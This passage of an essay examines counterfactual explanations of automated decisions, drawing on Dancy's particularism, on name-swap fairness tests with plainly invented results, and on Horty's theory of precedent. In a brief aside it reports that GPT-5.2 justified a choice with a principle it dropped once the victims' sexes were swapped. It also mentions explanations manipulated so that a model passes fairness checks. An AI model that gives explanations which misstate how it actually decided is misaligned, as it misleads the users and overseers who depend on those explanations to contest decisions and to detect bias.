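In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system, and a right based on public reason, roughly the idea that those in power must justify how they use it in terms that everyone subject to it could accept. They argue that each right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure the benefits people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar matters elsewhere in social and scientific policy.

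That last objection has little force against Vredenburgh, whose argument covers any opaque institution, including Kafka's court. Karlan and Kugelberg's main disagreement with Vredenburgh is over how often explanations are indispensable. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because people who get no explanation often can't discover that a decision was unjustified. Behm, for example, learned his score only through a friend.

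One can also object to opaque systems without claiming a right to explanation. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates those duties. On this view, at least part of the wrong lies in how a bank reaches its decision, whatever it tells the applicant afterwards.

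Even if nobody has a right to reasons, a person who receives a counterfactual explanation is likely to assume that the fact it mentions is the reason for the decision. Three variations on the tenant's case show how that assumption can be false.

### Two reasons, each enough alone

Suppose the user, who isn't the landlord, also mentions that the tenant paid late in March. The assistant now has two good reasons not to write that the tenant always paid on time. The user is in no position to know, and the claim is false. The assistant would still have left the claim out if the user had been the landlord, because of the late payment, or if the user hadn't mentioned March, because they weren't the landlord. Both facts justify leaving it out, but changing either one alone doesn't change the outcome, so someone who tests one fact at a time would conclude that neither matters.

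This can also hide discrimination. The bank in the earlier example requires a score of 6 and deducts one point from applicants of a certain ethnic group. An applicant from this group with an income of £40,000 and two years in the job scores 4 + 1 − 1 = 4. Without the deduction, she would score 5. With the deduction and £10,000 more income, she would also score 5. She reaches 6 only if both change. A regulator who reran the model with only her ethnicity changed would still get a refusal. The bank could truthfully say that her ethnicity alone made no difference to the decision, even though it had deducted a point for it.

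Testers can avoid this by changing several facts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten facts give 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in total. With 100 letters for each version, testing the pairs alone would take 4,500 letters.

Another useful test is whether a fact belongs to a set of facts that was enough for the decision but would not have been enough without it. Both the user's position and the late payment pass. The assistant could then say that either one alone would have kept the sentence out, which saves the user from correcting one and finding that the other still keeps the sentence out. Taylor's view is compatible with this case, since she claims only that difference-makers can partly explain an event, not that every reason is a difference-maker.

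### Conditions that are not reasons

A fact can also change the outcome without being a reason for it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, gives the example of a promise. Having promised to do something counts in favour of doing it, but perhaps not if the promise was made under duress. The absence of duress can therefore affect what one ought to do, but it doesn't itself count in favour of the act. It is an enabling condition, which allows the promise to count.

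The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds other roles that a fact can play. The fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, as long as the audience will appreciate it. If the remark is also offensive, that may defeat the reason, and the humour no longer counts at all. If the mood is too sombre, the humour may count for more.

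Even the assistant's original explanation may have named an enabling condition. Somebody's word that the tenant paid on time supports the sentence about rent, and being the landlord makes that word credible. This matters to the user because there is often more than one way to meet a condition. For example, someone who isn't the landlord could produce bank statements.

Other changes have no bearing on whether the outcome is right. A limit of 20 words would probably have removed the sentence from any letter. In the experiment with Reddit quarrels, a model might truthfully have told a poster that it would have sided with them if the instructions had been elsewhere in the prompt. The poster could learn from this only that the verdict doesn't deserve much trust.

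Some philosophers reject the distinction between reasons and enabling conditions. They would say that the whole reason to do something is that one freely promised to do it and it isn't immoral. Dancy replies that this longer description only guarantees that it contains a reason, and that the reason is still the promise. A counterfactual explanation can't settle the dispute, because it has the same form whether the changed fact is a reason, a condition or an accident of wording.

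### A reason that changes sides

Now suppose the user is the landlord but mentions that the tenant has been nothing but trouble and that they are eager for the tenant to leave. A landlord who wants to get rid of a tenant has a motive to write a glowing reference. Being the landlord made the user more credible in the original case, but here it may make them less credible than a neighbour who has nothing to gain. The original explanation was true, but someone who applied it to this request could get the wrong answer.

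Dancy gives examples from outside ethics too. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against doing it, but may count in favour of doing it as a protest against a law that interferes in private life. A fact that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason for it in another, or may even be a reason against it. Dancy calls this the holism of reasons.

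The landlord's case can also be described without any reversal. Knowing about the payments always counts towards trusting someone, having something to gain always counts against it, and being a landlord matters only because it is connected with these. The philosopher W. D. Ross similarly thought that some duties always count and that others derive from them. In Dancy's illustration, a father has a duty to go to London today to see his son only because he promised to. Dancy doubts that even the supposedly basic considerations always count the same way, since wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate without that being a reason to do it.

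In the landlord's case, the description without a reversal is more useful because it tells the user what to show. To check it, a tester would have to try all four combinations of who makes the request (a landlord or a neighbour) and whether that person wants the tenant to leave.

### Judging without principles

Holism is the main argument for moral particularism, which in its most radical form is the view that there are no defensible moral principles. Dancy thinks the strongest defensible version is more cautious. It allows that some principles may exist but denies the generalist view that sound moral judgment depends on a suitable supply of them.

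On the particularist view, a good judge uses experience to work out what matters in the case at hand and how it matters. Dancy compares this with knowing the word "and", which is used differently in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". Competent speakers handle both uses without a single core meaning that covers them.

Counterfactual explanations suit particularism. Particularists can justify a judgment by pointing to a similar, perhaps simpler case and showing how a fact matters there, rather than by deducing the judgment from a principle. The assistant does much the same when it compares the user's request with one from a landlord. Its answer expresses a judgment without implying a rule behind it. This fits Anthropic's general preference for judgment over rules.

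A language model's weights and the procedure for running them fix how it responds to every request, but this doesn't rule out that the model is a particularist. In ethics, philosophers on both sides of the debate over particularism typically accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect. In theory, then, one could list the right verdict for every possible situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides generally agree that such a list wouldn't count as a set of moral principles, since it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. The weights are like this list, and nobody could cite them to justify a letter.

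Good judgment in individual cases doesn't prove that no principle is behind it. Generalists point out that people can see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar follows rules. A learned norm might also be simple enough to state, although nobody has stated it.

### No guarantee about the next case

The drawback of a particularist answer is that it supports no firm conclusion about the next case. Dancy allows people to infer that a fact that mattered before might well matter again, but not that it must. A user who learns that a landlord's word would have been enough for this letter can't conclude that it will be enough for the next one. That makes it hard to plan, which is part of what Vredenburgh wants explanations to make possible. It also makes it hard to demand the same treatment as other people.

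Generalists reply that holism doesn't rule out principles, because reasons and the conditions that affect them may follow a pattern that someone could write down. For instance, the assistant might state a fact whenever the person vouching for it is in a position to know, has no motive to mislead, and hasn't said anything that contradicts it. This principle handles all the landlord examples so far, so they show only that a rule about landlords would be too crude.

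Another objection is that particularism puts all facts on the same level. If any fact can be a reason in a suitable context, causing pain seems no more special than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Some particularists answer that certain facts are reasons by default. Pain is bad unless something explains why it isn't, whereas shoelace colour matters only in special circumstances. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most versions of this answer are either implausible or too weak to solve the problem. An assistant needs some such distinction. Otherwise, if a user's name changed the letter, the assistant could present the name as a reason that happened to count in this case.

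Generalists also worry about special pleading, in which people make exceptions for themselves. A company that wants to refuse someone can always find some difference between two cases and call it decisive. Dancy's remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. Generalists find this unrealistic given human nature, and they seem to be right, at least about companies with money at stake. A principle that a company announces before it knows who will apply is harder to bend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions research in other fields, much of which suggests that rules do better than expert judgment.

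The most relevant generalist objection here is the philosopher Stephen Darwall's argument that people can hold one another accountable in the way morality requires only if they have principles they can state publicly. Particularists can reply that people can hold each other to account by discussing the reasons in the case at hand and whatever enables, defeats or strengthens those reasons.

### Asking why the fact mattered

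Follow-up questions show how this reply could work. Suppose the user asks why it matters whether they were the landlord, and the assistant answers that a landlord sees the payments arrive. The user then explains that they are the tenant's sister, managed the tenant's bank account and sent the rent every month. If the assistant now includes the sentence, that suggests knowledge of the payments mattered, not the role of landlord. If the assistant still leaves it out, it needs a further reason, perhaps that a sister wants the tenant to get the flat. The user can reply that landlords sometimes have a motive to exaggerate too. The user can challenge the reason given at each step, although nobody has stated a complete rule.

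This works only if the assistant has to identify a relevant difference when it treats similar cases differently. Everyone in the debate agrees that such a difference must exist, but Dancy notes that some philosophers would let a person judge two cases differently without knowing what it is. That may be acceptable when someone is making up their own mind, but not when a decision-maker owes others an answer, because the people owed an answer would have nothing to contest.

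The user needs only the part of the principle that bears on their letter, even if, as a generalist might say, the assistant has stated half a principle by the end of the conversation. A more serious problem is that the assistant's answers may not describe how it decides. In the self-driving car dilemma, GPT-5.2 defended its choice with a principle that it abandoned when the researchers swapped the men and women.

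The user can judge without an experiment whether seeing the payments is a good reason to trust someone. To find out whether the assistant's decisions follow that reason, someone has to submit more requests, for example one from a sister who sent the rent and one from a landlord who left the accounts to an agent and never saw the payments. If the landlord gets the sentence and the sister doesn't, the assistant's reason is good but doesn't account for its decisions.

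## Holding the decision-maker to its answers across people and over time

Two people who each earn £30,000 apply to the same bank for the same loan, and the bank refuses both. It tells one that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and the other that £52,000 would have been enough. Both explanations can be true, and each can give the smallest increase that would have worked for that applicant. The bank requires £7,000 more from one applicant than from the other, but neither can object to the difference because neither has seen the other's explanation.

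The difference may be fair, perhaps because the second applicant has larger debts. But the bank's model may also mark people down for their ethnicity or postcode. The letters would read the same in either case, because they mention only income.

Wachter and colleagues concede that it is unclear how counterfactual explanations could help enforce fairness, and they favour large-scale statistics for uncovering systematic bias. They also warn against trusting intuitions about what makes a model fair, citing research in which algorithms became slightly more racist and less accurate when they relied mainly on facts that people considered fair.

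### Comparing the letters

If someone collects the explanations, they can supply data for large-scale statistics and reveal unequal treatment that refusal rates hide. Suppose incomes in one group of applicants are spread evenly from £30,000 to £60,000, and the bank requires £45,000. In another group they are spread evenly from £37,000 to £67,000, and the bank requires £52,000. The bank refuses half of each group, so a regulator who compares refusal rates finds no difference. The letters explaining the refusals would show the £7,000 gap.

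Real letters would vary more, because applicants differ in their debts and much else. If the required income had a standard deviation of £10,000 within each group, and a consumer organisation collected 100 letters from each, the margin of error for the difference between the averages would be

1.96 × £10,000 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ £2,800

A gap of £7,000 would be clear, but one of £2,000 could be chance. Even a clear gap might be due to differences in debt, so the organisation would also have to compare applicants with similar finances, using their applications as well as their letters.

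The bank may also tell some people about income and others about time in the job, and those can't be sensibly averaged. A regulator could solve this by having the bank calculate the same figure for everyone it refuses, such as the income at which it would have accepted them, with all else unchanged. Applicants could still receive whichever explanation was most useful to them. Requiring a common figure wouldn't stop a company from building a model to pass the comparison, as in the experiments on manipulated explanations.

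### Changing only the group

A more direct test is to submit the same case twice, changing only the person's group. This can expose unequal treatment that a model's own explanations leave out. In the self-driving car dilemma, for example, Mayne and colleagues had to swap the men and women to discover that the victims' sex affected GPT-5.2's choice.

With a language model, a group may make a difference too small to show in any single case. Suppose a developer takes 500 requests for tenant references and submits each one twice, once with a name common in one ethnic group and once with a name common in another. These results are invented:

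| Result for the pair of letters | Pairs out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Both state that the tenant always paid on time | 10 |
| Only the letter with the first name does | 40 |
| Only the letter with the second name does | 20 |
| Neither does | 430 |

The sentence appears in 10% of letters with the first name and 6% with the second. Because the model's answers are partly random, some pairs would differ even if names had no effect, but then either letter would be equally likely to be the one with the sentence. The 60 differing pairs should therefore split roughly evenly. The usual test divides the imbalance by the square root of the number of differing pairs:

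(40 − 20) / √60 ≈ 2.6

Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large only about once in a hundred tests. The model treats the groups unequally, but of the 470 letters with the second name that lacked the sentence, only 40, or 9%, had a counterpart that included it. Telling one of these users that another name would have produced the sentence would nearly always be wrong, so few of them are owed a counterfactual explanation that mentions the name.

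Swapping a label also misses disadvantages that reach the system through other facts. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) discusses a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Under this standard, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Checking this requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else the system considers.

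For example, suppose a law school admits everyone who scores at least 33 on an entrance exam and never looks at race. Students from one group score 3 points higher than they otherwise would because more of them can afford coaching. The school rejects a student from another group who scores 31. Changing the race on the application would not change the decision. But if the causal model is right, the student would have scored 34 and been admitted as a member of the first group, so the decision fails the stricter standard.

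### What it means to have been of another race

Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that such statements about race have a clear enough meaning. In their example, an algorithm rejects a mortgage application from Nora, a Latina woman. The claim that she would have got the loan with an income of $60,000 instead of $40,000 is easy to understand. But the claim that she would have got it if she had not been Latina requires a second Nora who is the same in every other respect, and they ask what exactly would have to change to produce her.

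The answer depends on what race is. Some philosophers think races don't exist, in which case there is nothing to change. Others think race is real but social, so that being Latina means having a position in a society shaped by its history and by unequal power. That position can't be removed while the rest of a person's life stays the same. The swap makes most sense if race is a biological trait, like eye colour. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject that view as scientifically outdated, and warn that relying on it could reinforce the associations that fairness research is meant to combat.

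They also argue that there is no neutral way to decide which imagined situation is closest to the real one. Philosophers often illustrate the difficulty with the plausible claim that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. A world after a nuclear war is drastically different from ours. If the closest world is the one most like ours overall, it may be one in which Nixon presses the button and nothing happens, which would make the claim false. In Nora's case, someone has to decide whether her schooling, neighbourhood and savings stay fixed, and people with different experiences of race may decide differently.

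Kusner and colleagues had replied to such doubts by saying that researchers can vary one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people also disagree about what they perceive as race, so researchers must first say what they take race to be. They want developers to state what they think race is, whom they consulted, and what they lose by turning it into a variable, but they don't call for a ban on these methods.

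The objection is strong against claims about Nora but much weaker against claims about the lender's system. If the form has a box for ethnicity, anyone with access can change the entry and run the system again. Whether the system would have approved the form with a different entry has a definite answer, whatever race turns out to be. If it would have, the lender has something to answer for. Even if changing the entry makes no difference, race may still have played a part in Nora's refusal, since it may have affected her income or where she lives.

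A name is a less clear signal of ethnicity than a box on a form because it can also suggest a person's age, class or religion. If changing the name changes the model's output, the test doesn't show whether ethnicity or one of these other traits caused the change. Testers can use many names for each group and report exactly what they changed. Kasirzadeh and Smart's demand for explicit assumptions is especially useful in tests that use names.

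### Treating an explanation as a promise

Wachter and colleagues argue that advice about future decisions is reliable only if the model stays the same or the decision-maker freezes it for the person concerned. Barocas and colleagues attribute a bolder proposal to them, that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. For example, if a loan applicant makes the recommended change, the bank would have to grant the loan, however much its model has changed in the meantime. Barocas and colleagues leave open whether this is the right approach, but they see it as recognition that explanations may not serve their purpose without such a guarantee.

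A promise in the explanation's exact terms would never have to be kept, because the explanation describes the same applicant with only the income changed. A year later, the applicant is also older and has either been in the job longer or left it, so the law would have to define the promise differently.

The earlier applicant was told that £50,000 would have been enough, then moved to a new job at that salary and fell short again because their time in the job had gone back to zero. If the bank promised to lend to the applicant at that income whatever else happened, it must now lend, but if it promised only to apply its old model to the new facts, it can refuse. If the applicant had instead stayed in the old job and received a raise to £50,000, either promise would have required the bank to lend.

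The first promise is easier to understand, but it would oblige the bank to lend to someone who had since gone bankrupt. The second protects the bank but lets it refuse the applicant because of facts the letter never mentioned. A reasonable compromise would be to list in the letter the few facts that must not get worse.

Either promise could be expensive. Barocas and colleagues mention two reasons lenders retrain their models: a recession, and many borrowers changing their behaviour because of the explanations. In both cases the old model may approve people who are unlikely to repay, and a bank that kept its promises would have to lend to them anyway. It would also have to honour a promise to someone who met the condition by borrowing £5,000 from a cousin for a week, unless it had reserved the right to check.

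Promises to individuals can also make treatment less equal. If the bank raises its requirements, a first-time applicant may need £55,000, while a neighbour with an old letter needs only £50,000. A bank that has to keep its word also has a reason to overstate what is necessary. It could write £60,000 instead of £50,000. The higher figure would be sufficient, but it might discourage the applicant from trying. A time limit of perhaps a year would reduce the cost and the inequality, and a regulator could check that the stated change is no larger than necessary.

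### Promises about an AI assistant

Developers often replace a language model within months, faster than most people can change their finances. An explanation that was accurate for one version may be wrong for the next, even if the developer never meant to change the norm behind it.

The user who wants a tenant reference can add "as far as I know" and resubmit the request within a minute, so they don't need the norm to last long. A letting agency that designs its forms around the assistant's answers needs it to last for months. Only the developer can promise that, because it decides when to replace the model and what to train the next one to do.

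The developer could keep the old version available, as a bank could freeze its model for one applicant. That would preserve the norm exactly, but also every fault in the old version, and running many old versions costs money. Or the developer could turn explanations into tests for new versions. It would store the changed request with the result the assistant predicted, and run that request on each new model before release.

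Such a promise would have to be about rates. In the invented results for the tenant reference, the sentence appeared in 91 of 100 letters when the user was the landlord. The developer might promise that it will appear in at least 80 of 100 under the next version. If the true rate were still 91%, the count would almost never fall below 80 by chance, so a lower count would be good evidence that the norm had changed. Testing 1,000 stored requests this way would take 100,000 letters, which is feasible for a developer. If a request failed this test, the developer could train the model further or tell users that the assistant now handles such cases differently.

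The developer would need permission to store real requests, or could write similar ones instead. It would also need to reserve the right to withdraw a promise, for example if people were using a norm to obtain something dangerous. Even so, users would get notice, which they currently lack, when an answer they relied on no longer holds.

### When nobody knows the criteria in advance

Promises suit decisions whose criteria someone can set in advance. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that the criteria for many decisions can't be set in advance, and that demanding good explanations for these decisions makes them worse.

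Cordasco and Véliz address the argument that people have a right to explanation because they need to be informed to advocate for themselves. They argue that an explanation that serves this need has to be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth about the decision, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. Both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the criteria as they go. A general duty to give what Cordasco and Véliz call thick explanations would therefore systematically lower the quality of decisions. They conclude that people's interest in speaking up for themselves can't support a general right to such explanations on its own. An organisation may still owe people these explanations for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

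Cordasco and Véliz find the same conflict in human decisions. An editor who chooses first novels for a publisher, for example, may be good at it from long experience but unable to say fully what she responds to, and the next good novel may succeed for a reason she has never met. If she has to justify each rejection in a way that outsiders can check, she can choose by checkable criteria, such as length and genre, and miss good books. She can keep using her judgment and report honestly that the voice didn't convince her, which nobody can verify. Or she can keep using her judgment but give a checkable reason, such as length, that wasn't her real one.

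A neural network can be in a similar position, because it may predict well by using patterns that have no name. Its developer can restrict it to patterns that people can state and check, which makes it somewhat less accurate, or add an explanation afterwards that may not match how the network produces its decisions. A bank with a points system avoids this problem because it set its criteria in advance.

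This argument doesn't rule out counterfactual explanations. A publisher that used a model to select novels could run it on an altered manuscript and report truthfully that the decision would have changed. Others with access could check this. The publisher wouldn't have to restrict which patterns the model uses, because the explanation reveals so little about the criteria. The conflict with accuracy returns once the publisher has to treat its answer as binding, because it may later discover that the altered manuscript would have been a bad choice.

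The importance of accuracy also depends on the setting. Where the criteria are still unknown, it may take years to find out which decisions were accurate, and explanations can help people catch mistakes in the meantime. A system that is slightly less accurate on its own may then lead to better decisions overall. Metikoš and van Domselaar ask whether courts should accept less accuracy in return for AI that people can interpret. The case for this is strong in court, because a defendant who can't contest a decision has lost something important even if the decision was correct.

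### From explanations to precedents

Courts have long had to be consistent without knowing all the criteria in advance. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a court's decision can become a precedent, and later courts bound by it must decide similar cases the same way or identify a relevant difference. Explanations from past cases could bind a decision-maker similarly. The bank would then have to honor what it told one applicant for everyone in the same position.

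The philosopher John Horty gives an exact account of what following precedent requires. A case contains factors favouring each side. The court decides for one side and gives as its reason one or more of the factors favouring that side. This ranks the reason above all the losing side's factors in that case taken together. A later court may decide as it likes as long as it doesn't contradict a ranking set by earlier decisions.

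Suppose an assistant includes the sentence about rent for a landlord who has no payment records, and gives as its reason that the user is the landlord. This ranks being the landlord above the lack of records. The precedent would apply to later requests as follows:

| Later request | Factors for including the sentence | Factors against | What the precedent requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord who also lives next door | Landlord, neighbour | No records | Include the sentence |
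| A landlord who wants the tenant to leave | Landlord | No records, motive to exaggerate | Nothing, since the motive is new |
| A neighbour | Neighbour | No records | Nothing, since the user isn't the landlord |

If the assistant now leaves the sentence out for the landlord who wants the tenant to leave, and gives that motive as its reason, it sets another precedent: the motive outweighs being the landlord. The next landlord with the same motive and nothing further in their favour must get the same answer. The assistant doesn't need a complete rule about landlords to be held to its earlier answers when a new user asks.

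How strongly a precedent binds depends on the reason given for it. The assistant's original explanation mentioned both being the landlord and keeping the payment records, so as a precedent it would cover only landlords with records, even though being the landlord was nearly always enough. Explanations that change more facts than necessary therefore make weak precedents as well as poor advice. Unlike a judgment, a counterfactual explanation concerns a hypothetical case. A court's remarks about cases that aren't before it generally don't bind later courts, so for counterfactual explanations to bind, the law would have to give them more force than it gives such remarks.

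Precedents would require the bank from the beginning of this section to explain the difference between its two letters. It told the first applicant that £45,000 would have been enough. If the second applicant is otherwise similar, the bank would have to treat £45,000 as enough for them too or name a difference that justifies its decision, such as larger debts. If the only difference is ethnicity, the bank would have to stop treating them differently or put unlawful discrimination on record. A regulator or another independent body would need to keep the collection of precedents, because someone has to be able to see both cases.

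Holding a decision-maker to its earlier rankings comes close to writing rules. Horty shows that it is equivalent to treating each precedent as a rule that later courts can narrow with exceptions, provided the narrowed rule still gives the right result in every earlier case. As cases accumulate, fewer questions remain open. Precedents differ from ordinary rules mainly in when people write them. Nobody has to foresee the landlord who wants the tenant to leave, because the exception can be added when such a case arises.

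A published collection would also reveal much of the decision rule. A bank can keep its formula secret by showing the collection only to a regulator, but then applicants can't cite the precedents in their defence. Developers of language models have less to lose from publication, though dishonest users could search the collection for claims that would help them.

For a language model, someone would first have to turn requests in ordinary prose into factors. Horty's basic theory also assumes that each factor always favours the same side. Dancy would object that being the landlord can count for the sentence in one request and against it in another. The table deals with this by adding the motive as a separate factor, but people can only add factors they have noticed.

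The model also won't follow precedents merely because they exist. The developer could have it look up similar cases before it answers, or train it on the collection, and would then have to test whether its decisions agree with the precedents. Some precedents will turn out to be mistakes. A developer could overrule them, as courts can, as long as it announces the change and gives its reason instead of letting the next version of the model decide differently without notice.
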